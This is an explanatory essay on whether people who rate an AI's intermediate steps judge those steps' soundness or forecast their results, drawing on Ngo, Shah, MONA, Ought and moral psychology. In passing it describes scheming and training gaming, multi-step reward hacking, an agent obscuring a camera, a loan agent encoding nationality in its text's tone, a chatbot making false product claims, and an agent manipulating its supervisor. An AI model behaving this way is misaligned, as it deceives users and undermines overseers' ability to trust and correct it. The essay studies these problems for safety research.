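# Do people who rate intermediate steps really rate the results they expect?

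## What it means to rate a step before the result is known

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by reward. The system acts, a person or a program scores what it did, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An outcome reward depends on the result the system actually reached, such as the final answer to a sum, whether a program passes its tests, or a company's profit at the end of the year. A process reward is for a single step along the way. A step here is a piece of work that someone rates by itself, such as a line of reasoning, a call to a software tool, an email or a proposed action.

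People usually rate steps before anyone knows the final result, so it is not obvious what their ratings measure. A high rating could mean that the step is correct, that the rater expects it to lead to a good result, or only that it looks convincing.

### Why pay for steps at all

For a problem with a checkable answer, an outcome reward can follow a simple rule that gives 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as easy to collect and scale but sparse, because a single number at the end does not show which step caused the success or failure. A process reward replaces that number with a sum of scores, one for each step. This gives denser feedback, but the scores are harder to collect, and easier to exploit if they are badly specified.

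Outcome rewards also let through faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of training on grade-school word problems. A model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and one that learned to imitate worked human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with a correct final answer, however, 19.8% of the first model's contained at least one faulty step, against 11.4% of the second's. The size of that gap is uncertain because the human markers disagreed a good deal about what counted as a fault.

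The following year, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that step ratings could also lead to better results. OpenAI trained one automatic grader on final answers and another on feedback for each step, then had each pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The step-trained grader picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. OpenAI did not know how broadly this finding would apply beyond mathematics.

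The case for step ratings is different, and probably stronger, for long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), an overview of AI agents on such tasks, treats sparse and delayed reward as a central training problem and step-level scores as one response to it. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds that two runs with the same outcome reward can differ in whether recorded evidence supports their intermediate work. Sometimes the result also comes too late to be useful. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a company that wants a model to maximise the company's profit over the next year. It would take far too long to repeatedly let the model act and wait a year before rewarding it. The company can instead reward the model based on its own assessment of whether the model's short-term behaviour is leading toward profit.

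Other results are hard to check however long one waits. Uesato and colleagues ask how anyone would measure whether an assistant had changed its users' preferences. Their rule of thumb is to reward outcomes when they can be measured reliably and completely, and to reward steps otherwise.

### What step ratings might prevent

Safety researchers are also interested in step ratings because of what a capable model might do to get a high score. Carlsmith defines training gaming as a model deliberately pursuing high reward because it understands how its training works, much as an engineer might work for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. Scheming is training gaming in which the model seeks reward now to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith gave a gut estimate of about 25% for the chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human-level,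 understands its own situation and gets fairly standard training on long real-world tasks.

An outcome reward gives a model reason to pursue whatever scores well at the end, by any route that works. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise total user satisfaction, which may nudge users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action by itself, the nudging can still happen, but later satisfaction adds nothing to the reward for the nudge, so training does not select for it. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes a trainer who asks for a plan that looks good to humans and rewards it for looking good, whatever happens when someone tries it. A model seeking more reward then has only the person approving the plan to manipulate, whereas an outcome reward would have given it reason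 to tamper with events in the wider world.

The person rating a step can still be manipulated. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (updated 2025), Byrnes says that this approach trains a model to output proposals that look better than they are, but accepts that this is a milder problem than rewarding a system for harmful acts nobody noticed. Byrnes also doubts that the approach can produce powerful systems at a bearable cost.

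Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards of later steps, so even when each step is scored, a model can gain from an early step that makes the later ones easy to pass. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in experiments with step-level rewards. They call it multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets undeserved reward through several actions that work only together. To remove the incentive, they use myopic training, in which only an action's immediate reward reinforces it. They combine this with approval, a rating of how good the action seems for the future, given by someone who has not seen its consequences.

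### Expected reward in numbers

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total future reward that a system can expect from a situation. A Q-value gives the total it can expect if it takes a particular action in that situation and then acts as usual.

Suppose a solver is halfway through a problem and the only reward is 1 point for a correct final answer. If 8 of 10 continuations end correctly after action A and 3 of 10 do after action B, the Q-values are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. If the solver picks each action half the time, the value of its current state is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If it learns to always pick A, the value rises to 0.8, even though the problem hasn't changed. These numbers depend on who continues the solution, and they don't measure whether A is mathematically correct.

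When the only reward is for a right answer, a Q-value is the probability of success, and *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines it that way for reasoning steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the process reward itself as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer. In contrast, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes process reward models, which grade steps automatically, as predicting whether a step is correct, and reserves expected return for value functions. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) had made a similar distinction, in which reward concerns the steps so far and value concerns future outcomes. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) mention in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that both definitions are in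 use.

A step's soundness is different from its prospects. A step is sound if it was correct or justified given what was known when the system took it. Its prospects are how likely it is to lead to a good final result.

### Four first steps for one equation

The example here is the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, whose solutions are 2 and 3, with four things a student or a model might write first.

One way to start solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is to factor the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3), which is correct and leaves little work to do. Another is to multiply both sides by x, which gives x³ − 5x² + 6x = 0. This step is valid because any number that solves the first equation also solves the second, but it is useless because the new equation is harder and has an extra solution, 0.

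A third student writes that the solutions are always the prime factors of the last number, and since 6 = 2 × 3, they are 2 and 3. The answer is correct, but the rule is false, because it would also give 2 and 3 for x² − 7x + 6 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 6. The fourth student factors the left side into (x − 1)(x − 6), which equals x² − 7x + 6, and so solves the wrong equation and gets 1 and 6.

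The table gives both scores for each step. The figures for prospects are invented for an average student who finishes the problem alone and never checks an answer by putting it back into the equation.

| First step | Soundness | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Factor into (x − 2)(x − 3) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Multiply through by x | 1 | 0.30 |
| "Prime factors of 6" | 0 | 0.95 |
| Factor into (x − 1)(x − 6) | 0 | 0.05 |

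The two scores agree on the top and bottom rows, so only a rater's marks on the middle rows can show which score the rater had in mind. A step's prospects, unlike its soundness, also depend on the solver. A stronger solver would check its answers and discard the stray 0, which would rescue the second step, and it might well recover from the fourth.

Cases like the middle rows occur in practice. Uesato and colleagues show a solution, chosen because it was bad, to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total of 12 for two days.

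Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found both kinds of mismatch when they labelled steps automatically. They had a model continue from a step several times and scored the step by how often the continuations reached the right answer. Some continuations recovered from wrong steps, and others went wrong after right ones. A grader trained on 860,000 samples with these labels scored 40.1 out of 100 at locating the first error in a solution, while one trained on 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5. The first grader did slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions by final answer, with 65.9% correct against 64.9%. The two training sets differed in more than their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the labels' effect, but it fits the idea that the two kinds of label measured different things.

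A rater may also judge neither a step's soundness nor its prospects. Factoring into (x − 1)(x − 6) looks like a proper factorisation, and 1 × 6 equals 6, so a hurried rater who checks the constant term but not the middle coefficient will pass it. That rater is judging plausibility, which is how convincing a step seems whether or not it is right. Legibility is a separate quality, which is how easily a rater can follow a step. Multiplying through by x, for example, is easy to follow.

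No rater has the figures in the right-hand column either. A person can only forecast them, and even experts' forecasts can be badly wrong. In AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues use it as an example of a move whose advantage no human overseer could have predicted.

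### A step that nobody can check for six months

A rater can always check the solution to an equation by putting the numbers back in. Suppose instead that an AI research agent is studying whether a tutoring programme helps adults learn to read, and it proposes a six-month pilot study in four colleges before any full trial. In the procedure Byrnes describes, the system pauses before carrying out the proposed step, and a person rates how reasonable the step looks. The score is used to adjust only what the system did since it completed its previous step. An outcome reward would take at least six months to arrive, so twenty rounds of training, each building on the last, would take at least ten years.

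The same distinction applies here as in the algebra. A pilot that carefully establishes something earlier studies have already settled is valid but useless, like multiplying through by x. A pilot with no comparison group is unsound, because many adults might have improved over six months anyway. If the programme does work, that pilot's conclusion will be true but reached for a bad reason, like the rule about prime factors.

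Soundness is harder to define for a pilot study than for multiplying by x, which is valid whatever its purpose. A pilot is justified only in relation to its purpose, and so partly by what one can reasonably expect it to deliver. A rater who asks whether the pilot is a justified next step may therefore already be forecasting. People disagree about how much of that forecast a rater can set aside and still have something left to rate.

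Uesato and colleagues noted in passing that a person evaluating intermediate steps could be judging the steps directly or deferring to judgments of the outcomes those steps produce. Experiments can help show which of these people do and whether instructions can change it.

The other question is whether it matters for training if raters judge by forecast. If they do, the model receives a predicted-outcome reward, which is a process reward based on the rater's forecast of where the step leads. The actual result still doesn't affect the score, so one could argue that the protection remains. Carlsmith is less comfortable with this, because he sees rewarding short-term behaviour by one's assessment of where it leads as a way of deliberately giving a model goals that extend beyond the period its training rewards, and he considers such goals a precondition of scheming. He also acknowledges that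 if the assessor is good enough and hard enough to manipulate, a model may do just as well by pursuing the long-term goal directly as by gaming the assessments.

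## The view that rating a step is forecasting its result

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Arguments against myopic training* that step ratings good enough to train a capable agent must already contain forecasts of results. He was responding to the hope behind several safety proposals that an agent won't make dangerous long-term plans if trainers never reward it for the long-term consequences of its actions. Farquhar and colleagues cite the essay as the work that questions the value of their kind of method, and they thank Ngo for conversations about how such methods fail.

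### What the rater has to work out

Myopic training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. If an early action matters because of its effects many steps later, its own reward has to include an estimate of the value of those effects. Ngo calls this reward the approval function, M(s, a), which is the rating a supervisor gives action a in situation s when the agent takes it, regardless of what happens next.

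Suppose the agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the supervisor can give it 0 and reward the agent later, once a reply shows how good the email was. Training then passes credit back to the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to rate the email immediately, which in Ngo's view means predicting what it will lead to. A speech is likewise easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and a startup idea after someone has tried it.

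Ngo thinks this makes the supervisor's job much harder. A simple program can determine who won a game of Go, and AlphaGo could learn on its own which moves had led to the win. A supervisor rating each move would have had to understand its advantages first, which Ngo thinks would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. The supervisor would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. Farquhar and colleagues concede much of this, saying it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce a move like AlphaGo's 37th with their method. Silver and Sutton (2025), quoted in Xu's *The Policy Cliff* (2025), make a related complaint about language models. They say the models' rewards typically rest on "human prejudgement" and so lack a direct grounding in reality.

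Ngo allows some exceptions. Plans that run for years or decades require forecasts under any method. The argument also applies less to systems that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. And a supervisor might judge some of an agent's thoughts immediately, such as a plan to manipulate someone. Later evidence helps even there, since a plan that changes greatly when the supervisor starts paying more attention was probably manipulative. But Ngo thinks discouraging bad thoughts isn't enough to make an agent competent, because the supervisor also has to encourage actions that lead to good consequences.

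### From approval to reward and back

Ngo backs this up mathematically. An optimal Q-function gives the reward an agent can expect over time if it takes a given action and then acts as well as possible. Every approval function is the optimal Q-function of some reward, so every myopic training set-up has an ordinary counterpart that favours the same actions.

If the action leads to situation s′, the optimal Q-function satisfies

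Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward and the maximum is over a′, the actions available next. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it.

Putting M in place of Q and solving for R gives

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

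An agent that receives this reward and looks ahead adds back exactly what the formula subtracted, so its total is M(s, a). If s′ is random, the two terms still cancel for each possible s′.

Xu gives the standard argument that only M solves the equation for this reward. Applying the equation shrinks any difference between two candidates. Suppose the largest difference between two solutions is d. Both contain the same immediate reward, and their best next values differ by at most d, so the solutions can differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0. M is therefore the optimal Q-function of R.

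Suppose the research agent studying adult literacy can propose a pilot with a comparison group, which the supervisor rates 8, or one without, which the supervisor rates 5. The supervisor would rate the best next action 10 after the first pilot and 4 after the second. With γ = 0.9, the conversion works as follows.

| Proposed pilot | Approval | Best next approval | Reward | Adding the future back |
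|---|---|---|---|---|
| With comparison group | 8 | 10 | 8 − 9 = −1 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Without comparison group | 5 | 4 | 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 | 1.4 + 3.6 = 5 |

The better pilot gets the lower reward because the formula sets the value of what comes next slightly higher than that pilot's approval. A myopic agent trained on the approvals and an ordinary agent trained on the rewards would both choose the better pilot, but a myopic agent trained on the rewards would choose the other one.

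Ngo concludes that myopic training doesn't by itself discourage long-term planning. Like an ordinary agent, an agent trained on Q-values benefits from working out how to reach situations with high reward, because it can then identify which action will score highest.

The conversion can't be done exactly when the agent has a continuous range of actions, because nobody can check them all to find the maximum, though Ngo expects that something very nearly equivalent would usually be possible. The argument also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its training. If agents could raise their own scores in certain situations, an ordinary agent would have reason to seek out those situations, but a myopic one mostly would not.

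### What the equivalence leaves open

The result holds for any M, so it can't show how a rater arrived at the numbers. The formula would produce a reward whether the rater forecast results, checked the algebra or chose numbers at random. A comment on Ngo's essay makes a similar point. If each action's approval is a random number, drawn once and then kept, an agent that always takes the highest-rated action is maximising some reward, but that is no reason to expect it to seek power.

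The ratings don't determine γ either. With γ = 0.5, the two pilots' rewards would be 8 − 5 = 3 and 5 − 2 = 3, so the rewards that differed before are now equal. It would be odd to say that a supervisor who wrote down 8 and 5 had worked out one of these sets of rewards rather than another.

More important for what ratings measure, a commenter noted that the equivalence fails for some approval functions if the reward may depend only on states or outcomes. For example, correct factoring and the false rule about prime factors both give the answers 2 and 3 for x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Suppose the state records only those answers. Someone rating soundness gives the factoring 1 and the false rule 0, but a reward that depends only on the answers must be the same for both, so it can't reproduce the ratings. Ngo's formula can, because it lets the reward depend on the action and so be higher for the correct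 reasoning. The equivalence is therefore between approval and some reward, not necessarily an outcome reward, and it holds even for a rater who cares only about soundness.

Later work has made the connection between Q-functions and rewards more precise. *From r to Q\** (2024) proves that they correspond one to one when a language model writes text piece by piece, where each action has only one possible result and the model can never return to an earlier state. In the general case, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), the Q-function fixes only the average reward over the states an action may lead to. If an action leads to either of two states equally often, rewards of 1 and 1 give it the same Q-value as rewards of 0 and 2. So even someone who knew γ and had perfect ratings couldn't always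 work out the rewards.

Two set-ups that favour the same actions may also differ in how easily an agent learns from them. In the comments on Ngo's essay, the safety researcher Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, asked why anyone would convert approval into reward, since the agent would then have to work out again how good each action is, which it could have learned directly from the approval. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better if this were the only change. Ordinary training has the advantage when the supervisor can use later events to correct earlier ratings.

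### A dilemma about detailed forecasts

Ngo also doubts that rating in advance protects a supervisor from manipulation over many steps, because forecasts detailed enough to train a competent agent will tend to carry the manipulation too.

Ngo imagines an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph gives it room to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in that prediction and is slightly persuaded by it. The supervisor then rates the opening paragraph slightly higher, which reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate the supervisor.

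One objection is that the supervisor could predict that propaganda was coming without predicting its wording. Ngo answers that the propaganda may be part of what makes the book sell, so the supervisor has to analyse it well enough to know its effects. And if the supervisor can't predict the text in that much detail, they can't reward other plans that depend on such detail. If an agent makes the nuts and bolts for a rocket months in advance, for example, the supervisor has to know at that point which ones the rocket will need. Engineering generally tolerates less imprecision than persuasion, so Ngo thinks it unlikely, though possible, that a forecast could be precise enough for the rocket but too vague to reproduce the propaganda.

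The novel example depends on the supervisor predicting what the agent will write. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that supervisors could instead predict how they would finish the task themselves, and approve a step if it would help them do so. A supervisor who did this would imagine writing the remaining chapters themselves, without the propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the ratings correctly reflect how well an expert would do after taking over at each point, and training works perfectly, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the action at every step that would leave the expert best placed to finish.

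So a supervisor can train a competent agent without predicting the agent's own plan. But Farquhar and colleagues call this the most restrictive option for the agent, because the supervisor must be able to complete the whole plan, which for a rocket means being able to build one. They expect it will often be better for the supervisor to predict how useful an action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does. This is closer to what Ngo had in mind, and the objection applies to it more strongly. The agent could help by explaining why it needs a particular bolt, so the supervisor wouldn't have to think of the bolt first. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

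They also tested how accurate forecasts need to be, using a simple grid world where an agent should push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. The researchers rated actions by their value under a well-behaved strategy, then added random noise to the ratings. More noise made good behaviour less consistent. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could do well without cheating if training let it look the right number of steps ahead, though such training might no longer be strictly myopic.

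This is only weak evidence against Ngo. The ratings began as correct values for the desired behaviour, and the errors were random. But a supervisor who doesn't know that a rocket needs a certain bolt will make the same mistake every time.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the dilemma. A language model agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. When the agent was trained myopically, with a second language model rating the rewriting, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced that rating with the score a frozen model got when it finished the task from the agent's rewritten text. The agent learned to convey nationality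 through the text's tone.

Ngo's argument implies the second result, since letting another model finish the task works like a very detailed forecast. In the first result, a coarse rating prevented the trick and still produced a competent agent, a combination Ngo thought unlikely. But the task had only two steps, and the decision had its own reward, so the rater had very little to foresee, unlike someone rating steps in building a rocket.

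Better forecasters wouldn't necessarily help, because the score they predict leaves out something the supervisor cares about. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a supervisor who sets up a prediction market on how well the loan agent will score. Traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the supervisor would then unknowingly reward the trick.

Ngo accepted one possible exception, raised by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A supervisor could give their own best answer and train the model to match it, so nobody would judge the consequences of what the model does. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* describes a model of this sort, which may reason extensively about consequences, but only to work out what an idealised overseer would do. Ngo thought Hubinger's point was reasonable but didn't expect imitation to compete with other training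 methods.

### Letting the rater watch first

If forecasting is the difficulty, the supervisor could wait to see the results before rating. Ngo calls this semi-myopia: the supervisor sees the agent's whole trajectory, including what followed from its actions, and then rates each action separately. Training is still myopic, but the supervisor can, for example, read the reply to an email before rating the email.

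Shah had suggested semi-myopic ratings as an answer to the complaint that rating in advance is too hard. Ngo replied that they give up the protection against manipulation. Suppose a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking that the final situation is wonderful. The supervisor then approves, in hindsight, of every action that led there, and training reinforces them all, much as it would if the earlier actions were credited with a high reward at the end. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't let the agent take that many before rating them. Semi-myopic ratings also don't count as approval in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because they depend on observed consequences.

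A related method shows the rater a simulated result instead of the real one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) assume, much as Ngo does, that people judge an assistant's advice by predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice can influence the prediction. They trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings from a language model standing in for customers. Satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the simulated customers fell below zero. In one case the chatbot falsely said that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the rater instead saw a simulated result of the purchase before rating, the benefit rose and ended positive. Because the raters in training were simulated, this is much weaker evidence about how people rate than about what such ratings can do to a chatbot.

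Simulated results helped here but brought the cheating back in the loan experiment, probably because the agents could influence different things. The chatbot could affect what a customer bought, but Liang and colleagues simulated what happened afterwards independently of its sales talk, so claiming that a product had 8K resolution couldn't change whether it did. In the loan experiment, the frozen model based its decision on the agent's summary, so the agent could change the result through what it wrote.

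### Whether people can approve in any other way

Shah eventually wrote that his main disagreement with Ngo was whether people can give approval in any way other than by estimating how good an action's consequences are. Ngo broadly agreed with that description.

Ngo thinks people reason in terms of outcomes by default. A supervisor who is asked to approve an action predicts its results and evaluates those, which amounts to calculating a reward mentally and converting it into a value. If so, Ngo says, the supervisor might as well skip the prediction and look at what actually happens. Shah replied that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb.

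They discussed the question using the example of an agent that collects berries. Ngo argued that a supervisor who approves of actions insofar as they should lead to more berries will also approve of gaining power, since power helps to get berries. Shah said that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo answered that a reward could penalise this too, if the supervisor was equally able to notice it. The example doesn't decide the matter, because the supervisor's disapproval could come from a forecast of a takeover's results or from a simple rule against it.

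The same ambiguity affects Ngo's broader argument. To train a competent agent, ratings have to favour actions that are likely to turn out well, but it doesn't follow that the rater forecast anything. A supervisor who marks down a pilot study for having no comparison group may only be applying a rule. Ngo could reply that people adopted the rule because of how earlier studies turned out, so the rating still depends on someone having looked at results.

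Shah and Ngo disagreed even about supervisors more intelligent than the agent. Shah accepted that a less intelligent supervisor would probably have to focus on consequences, but hoped to avoid this by using AI assistance to keep the supervisor more intelligent than the agent. Ngo had also mainly been considering a more intelligent supervisor, and still expected the ratings to be based on outcomes.

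Ngo said a compelling argument against this view would show how to train an agent to superhuman level on a task as complex as Go, without valuing outcomes in a way that brings back the same problems and without gaining much from seeing the actual consequences. Ngo suggested one possibility, working out what good reasoning steps look like and rewarding those regardless of where they lead, but thought this would be very hard.

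## The view that a step can be judged on its soundness alone

Ngo's suggestion of rewarding good reasoning steps regardless of their outcome is close to a proposal from Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. In *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that the main alternative to judging something by how well it works in practice is to ask whether it is "structurally the right thing to do".

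### Trusting a result before seeing it

Ought gives examples of people who trust a result they haven't observed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules. Programmers expect an algorithm to behave as intended because they've reasoned about what each function and line does. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by the sediment around them, and date the sediment by minerals that preserve a trace of the Earth's magnetic polarity at the time.

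All of these people have expectations about the result. Ought argues that the expectations come from reasoning rather than from having seen the final results of very similar tasks. Ngo could accept that, since a supervisor who predicts results by careful reasoning is still predicting them.

The telescope example supports the soundness view better if we look at the order of the judgments. An engineer might check that a hinge can bear its load, check the other parts, and only then conclude that the telescope will probably unfold. The verdict on the hinge doesn't depend on that conclusion, and would be the same if the engineer expected the rocket to explode on launch.

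People can judge a step on its soundness alone only if they have a standard for the step that is separate from the result. Ought says the fundamental problem for its approach is splitting a long task into short subtasks that each make sense independently, so that people can demonstrate or rate them one at a time. The system's designer can do the splitting, or the system can do it as one more subtask.

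Ought's example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reader first clarifies the question and searches for papers. For each study, they ask whether it addresses the question, had participants similar to them, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They discard the studies that fail and combine the rest. If none are left, they relax the question and search again. A rater can mark the answer to "Is this a randomised trial?" right or wrong without knowing whether iron will help.

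For contrast, Ought describes MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. Training adjusted all its components together to increase reward. One component looks like a model of the game, because it takes a position and a move and produces the next position, but it needn't represent the game in a way that people can interpret. Nobody could rate its output as a step, because its only function is to help the whole program win.

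Another of Ought's examples, a business adviser, fits the soundness view less well. The adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor "in foresight", after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. For a product launch, looking good in foresight seems to mean looking likely to succeed. Ought does treat it as a partial move toward outcomes if an opaque program predicts long-term results and uses those predictions to choose between equally promising decisions. But the supervisor could still make the same kind of prediction.

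### How much a rater can check without looking ahead

The soundness view is most convincing for deductions, calculations and compliance with rules, and least convincing for choices of direction. The table gives examples from the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the iron review and the research agent studying adult literacy.

| Step | What a rater can check now | What depends on where it leads |
|---|---|---|
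| Factor the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 | Whether the two sides are equal | Nothing |
| Calculate an average reading score | Whether the arithmetic is right | Nothing |
| Get learners' consent before testing them | Whether the agent followed the rule | Nothing |
| Discard a study for its risk of bias | Whether the risk exceeds the stated limit | Whether that limit gives a useful review |
| Choose a lemma to prove first | Whether the lemma is true, if the proof is short | Whether it helps to prove the theorem |
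| Choose a pilot study | Whether the design suits its purpose | Whether the answer is worth six months |

A lemma is a smaller result that someone proves on the way to a larger one. Suppose a student wants to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n, and notices that it equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. The student could first prove that any three consecutive numbers include a multiple of 3, or that they add up to a multiple of 3. Both lemmas are true and easy to prove, so they are equally sound. But only the first helps, because the theorem is about the product, not the sum.

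In this case a rater can find out which lemma helps by doing a little more algebra. In a research problem, often nobody knows which lemma will help until someone finishes the proof, so a rater who prefers one can only be predicting that it will help.

A defender of the soundness view could say that the rater should judge the reasons for a choice, not the choice itself. If the agent's reason is that earlier studies covered only younger adults, the rater can check whether that's true. This helps, but the reasons usually have to support a claim such as "this study will probably tell us whether the tutoring works". A rater who calls that claim justified is accepting a forecast, though a well-supported one. So when a step sets the direction of the work, it is hard to judge whether the choice was sound given what was known without also judging how likely it was to succeed.

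Ought's description of question-answering systems suggests the same division. In the purely process-based version, people demonstrate or rate each part of the work, including the search queries. In a mixed version, which Ought identifies with OpenAI's WebGPT, the system learns which queries lead to highly rated final answers. Results therefore guide what the system looks for, which is a choice of direction.

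A trainer who judges steps on soundness alone will reward valid steps that make no progress toward a solution. Multiplying x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by x is sound, so it gets full marks. Multiplying by x again gives x⁴ − 5x³ + 6x² = 0 and gets full marks again. If the trainer adds up the marks, a model can raise its total indefinitely without solving the equation.

A rater could prevent this with another rule, such as marking down any step that raises the highest power of x. The rater can easily check that without forecasting the result, but the rule is wrong for x + 6/x = 5. The obvious first step there is to multiply by x, which gives x² + 6 = 5x, the original equation rearranged. A better rule would allow multiplying by x to clear a fraction. Adding exceptions like this brings the rule closer to what helps, and presumably teachers arrived at it that way.

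A rater can judge much of the pilot study without an opinion on whether the tutoring works, because a good pilot is useful either way. The rater can check that it has a comparison group and that earlier studies haven't already answered its question. The number of learners can also be calculated, but the calculation depends on how large an improvement the pilot should be able to detect, and a researcher may choose that figure based on what they expect to find. The rater can't tell from these checks whether this pilot is a better use of six months than some other study.

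### Habits in place of forecasts

Shah replied to Ngo that people mostly act on learned habits and predict consequences only when they face something new. Shah gave the example that most people reject killing one person to give that person's organs to five others, and doubted that they usually reach this judgment by predicting the outcomes and working out how good those are.

Someone who simply counted lives would approve of the killing, but someone who looked further ahead could reject it, for example because patients would stop trusting hospitals. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) make this point in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill several people. The push might weaken the norm against killing or make people afraid of footbridges. So the verdict alone doesn't show how someone reached it.

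The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) distinguishes two ways of evaluating an action. In outcome-based evaluation, a person predicts what the action will cause and values that. In action-based evaluation, the person has attached a value to the action itself through past reward and punishment. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) draws much the same distinction.

A standard experiment with rats shows the difference. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it loses interest in food and return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat presses the lever again, which makes no sense if it is pressing in order to eat. Under other conditions rats behave as if they take the food's lost value into account, so Cushman concludes that they, like humans, have both kinds of mechanism.

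Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), looked for action-based evaluation in people. They asked some participants to perform five pretend attacks, including firing a fake gun into an experimenter's face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else perform the attacks, and a third performed harmless actions with similar movements, such as cutting a cardboard loaf. The experimenter stressed that everything was pretend and nobody would be hurt.

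The researchers measured resistance to blood flow, which rises when blood vessels narrow and which earlier work had linked to negative stress. Before the action, resistance rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform an attack, 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in the harmless group. If the participants had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have been about as stressful as performing, since the injury was the same.

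This is fairly good evidence that people can react against an action without expecting a bad result, but it has some weaknesses. The researchers left 33 of the 108 participants out of the physical measurements, mostly because of faulty equipment, errors or implausible readings. In questionnaires, the performers didn't report significantly worse feelings than the watchers. Performing may also have been stressful because it is embarrassing to do something so strange to someone, and cutting a cardboard loaf wouldn't control for that embarrassment.

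A bodily reaction is also quite different from a rating. Only one participant refused to perform any of the actions, so people seem to have acted largely on the knowledge that nobody would be hurt, even if their bodies reacted. A rater could likewise approve a step despite feeling uneasy about it.

Other studies come closer to rating, because they asked people to judge what someone else did. In work that Cushman describes, participants first said how upset they would be by, for example, stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife in a play, or seeing a footballer break a leg. They then judged other people's actions in moral dilemmas. Those who were more upset by the fake stabbing were much more likely to condemn harming one person to save several, even when two years passed between the tasks. Distress at injuries like the footballer's predicted these judgments weakly or not at all. Miller and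 Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people condemn others' harmful acts partly because they are averse to doing such things themselves.

Cushman also discusses harmless acts that people condemn. People often justify condemning these acts by citing possible harms, but still condemn them after accepting that there are none. If raters do the same, they could explain a low rating by citing a bad result they expect, even if that expectation didn't affect the rating.

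This supports Shah's claim that people can evaluate actions without predicting their results. But the experiments concern violence and other moral matters, which provoke unusually strong reactions, and raters may not react the same way to a badly designed pilot study.

### Whether a habit is a stored forecast

The main objection, which came up over the rule about comparison groups, is that people keep the habits that worked. A supervisor who judges a step by habit would then be relying on an old forecast of its results without working it out again.

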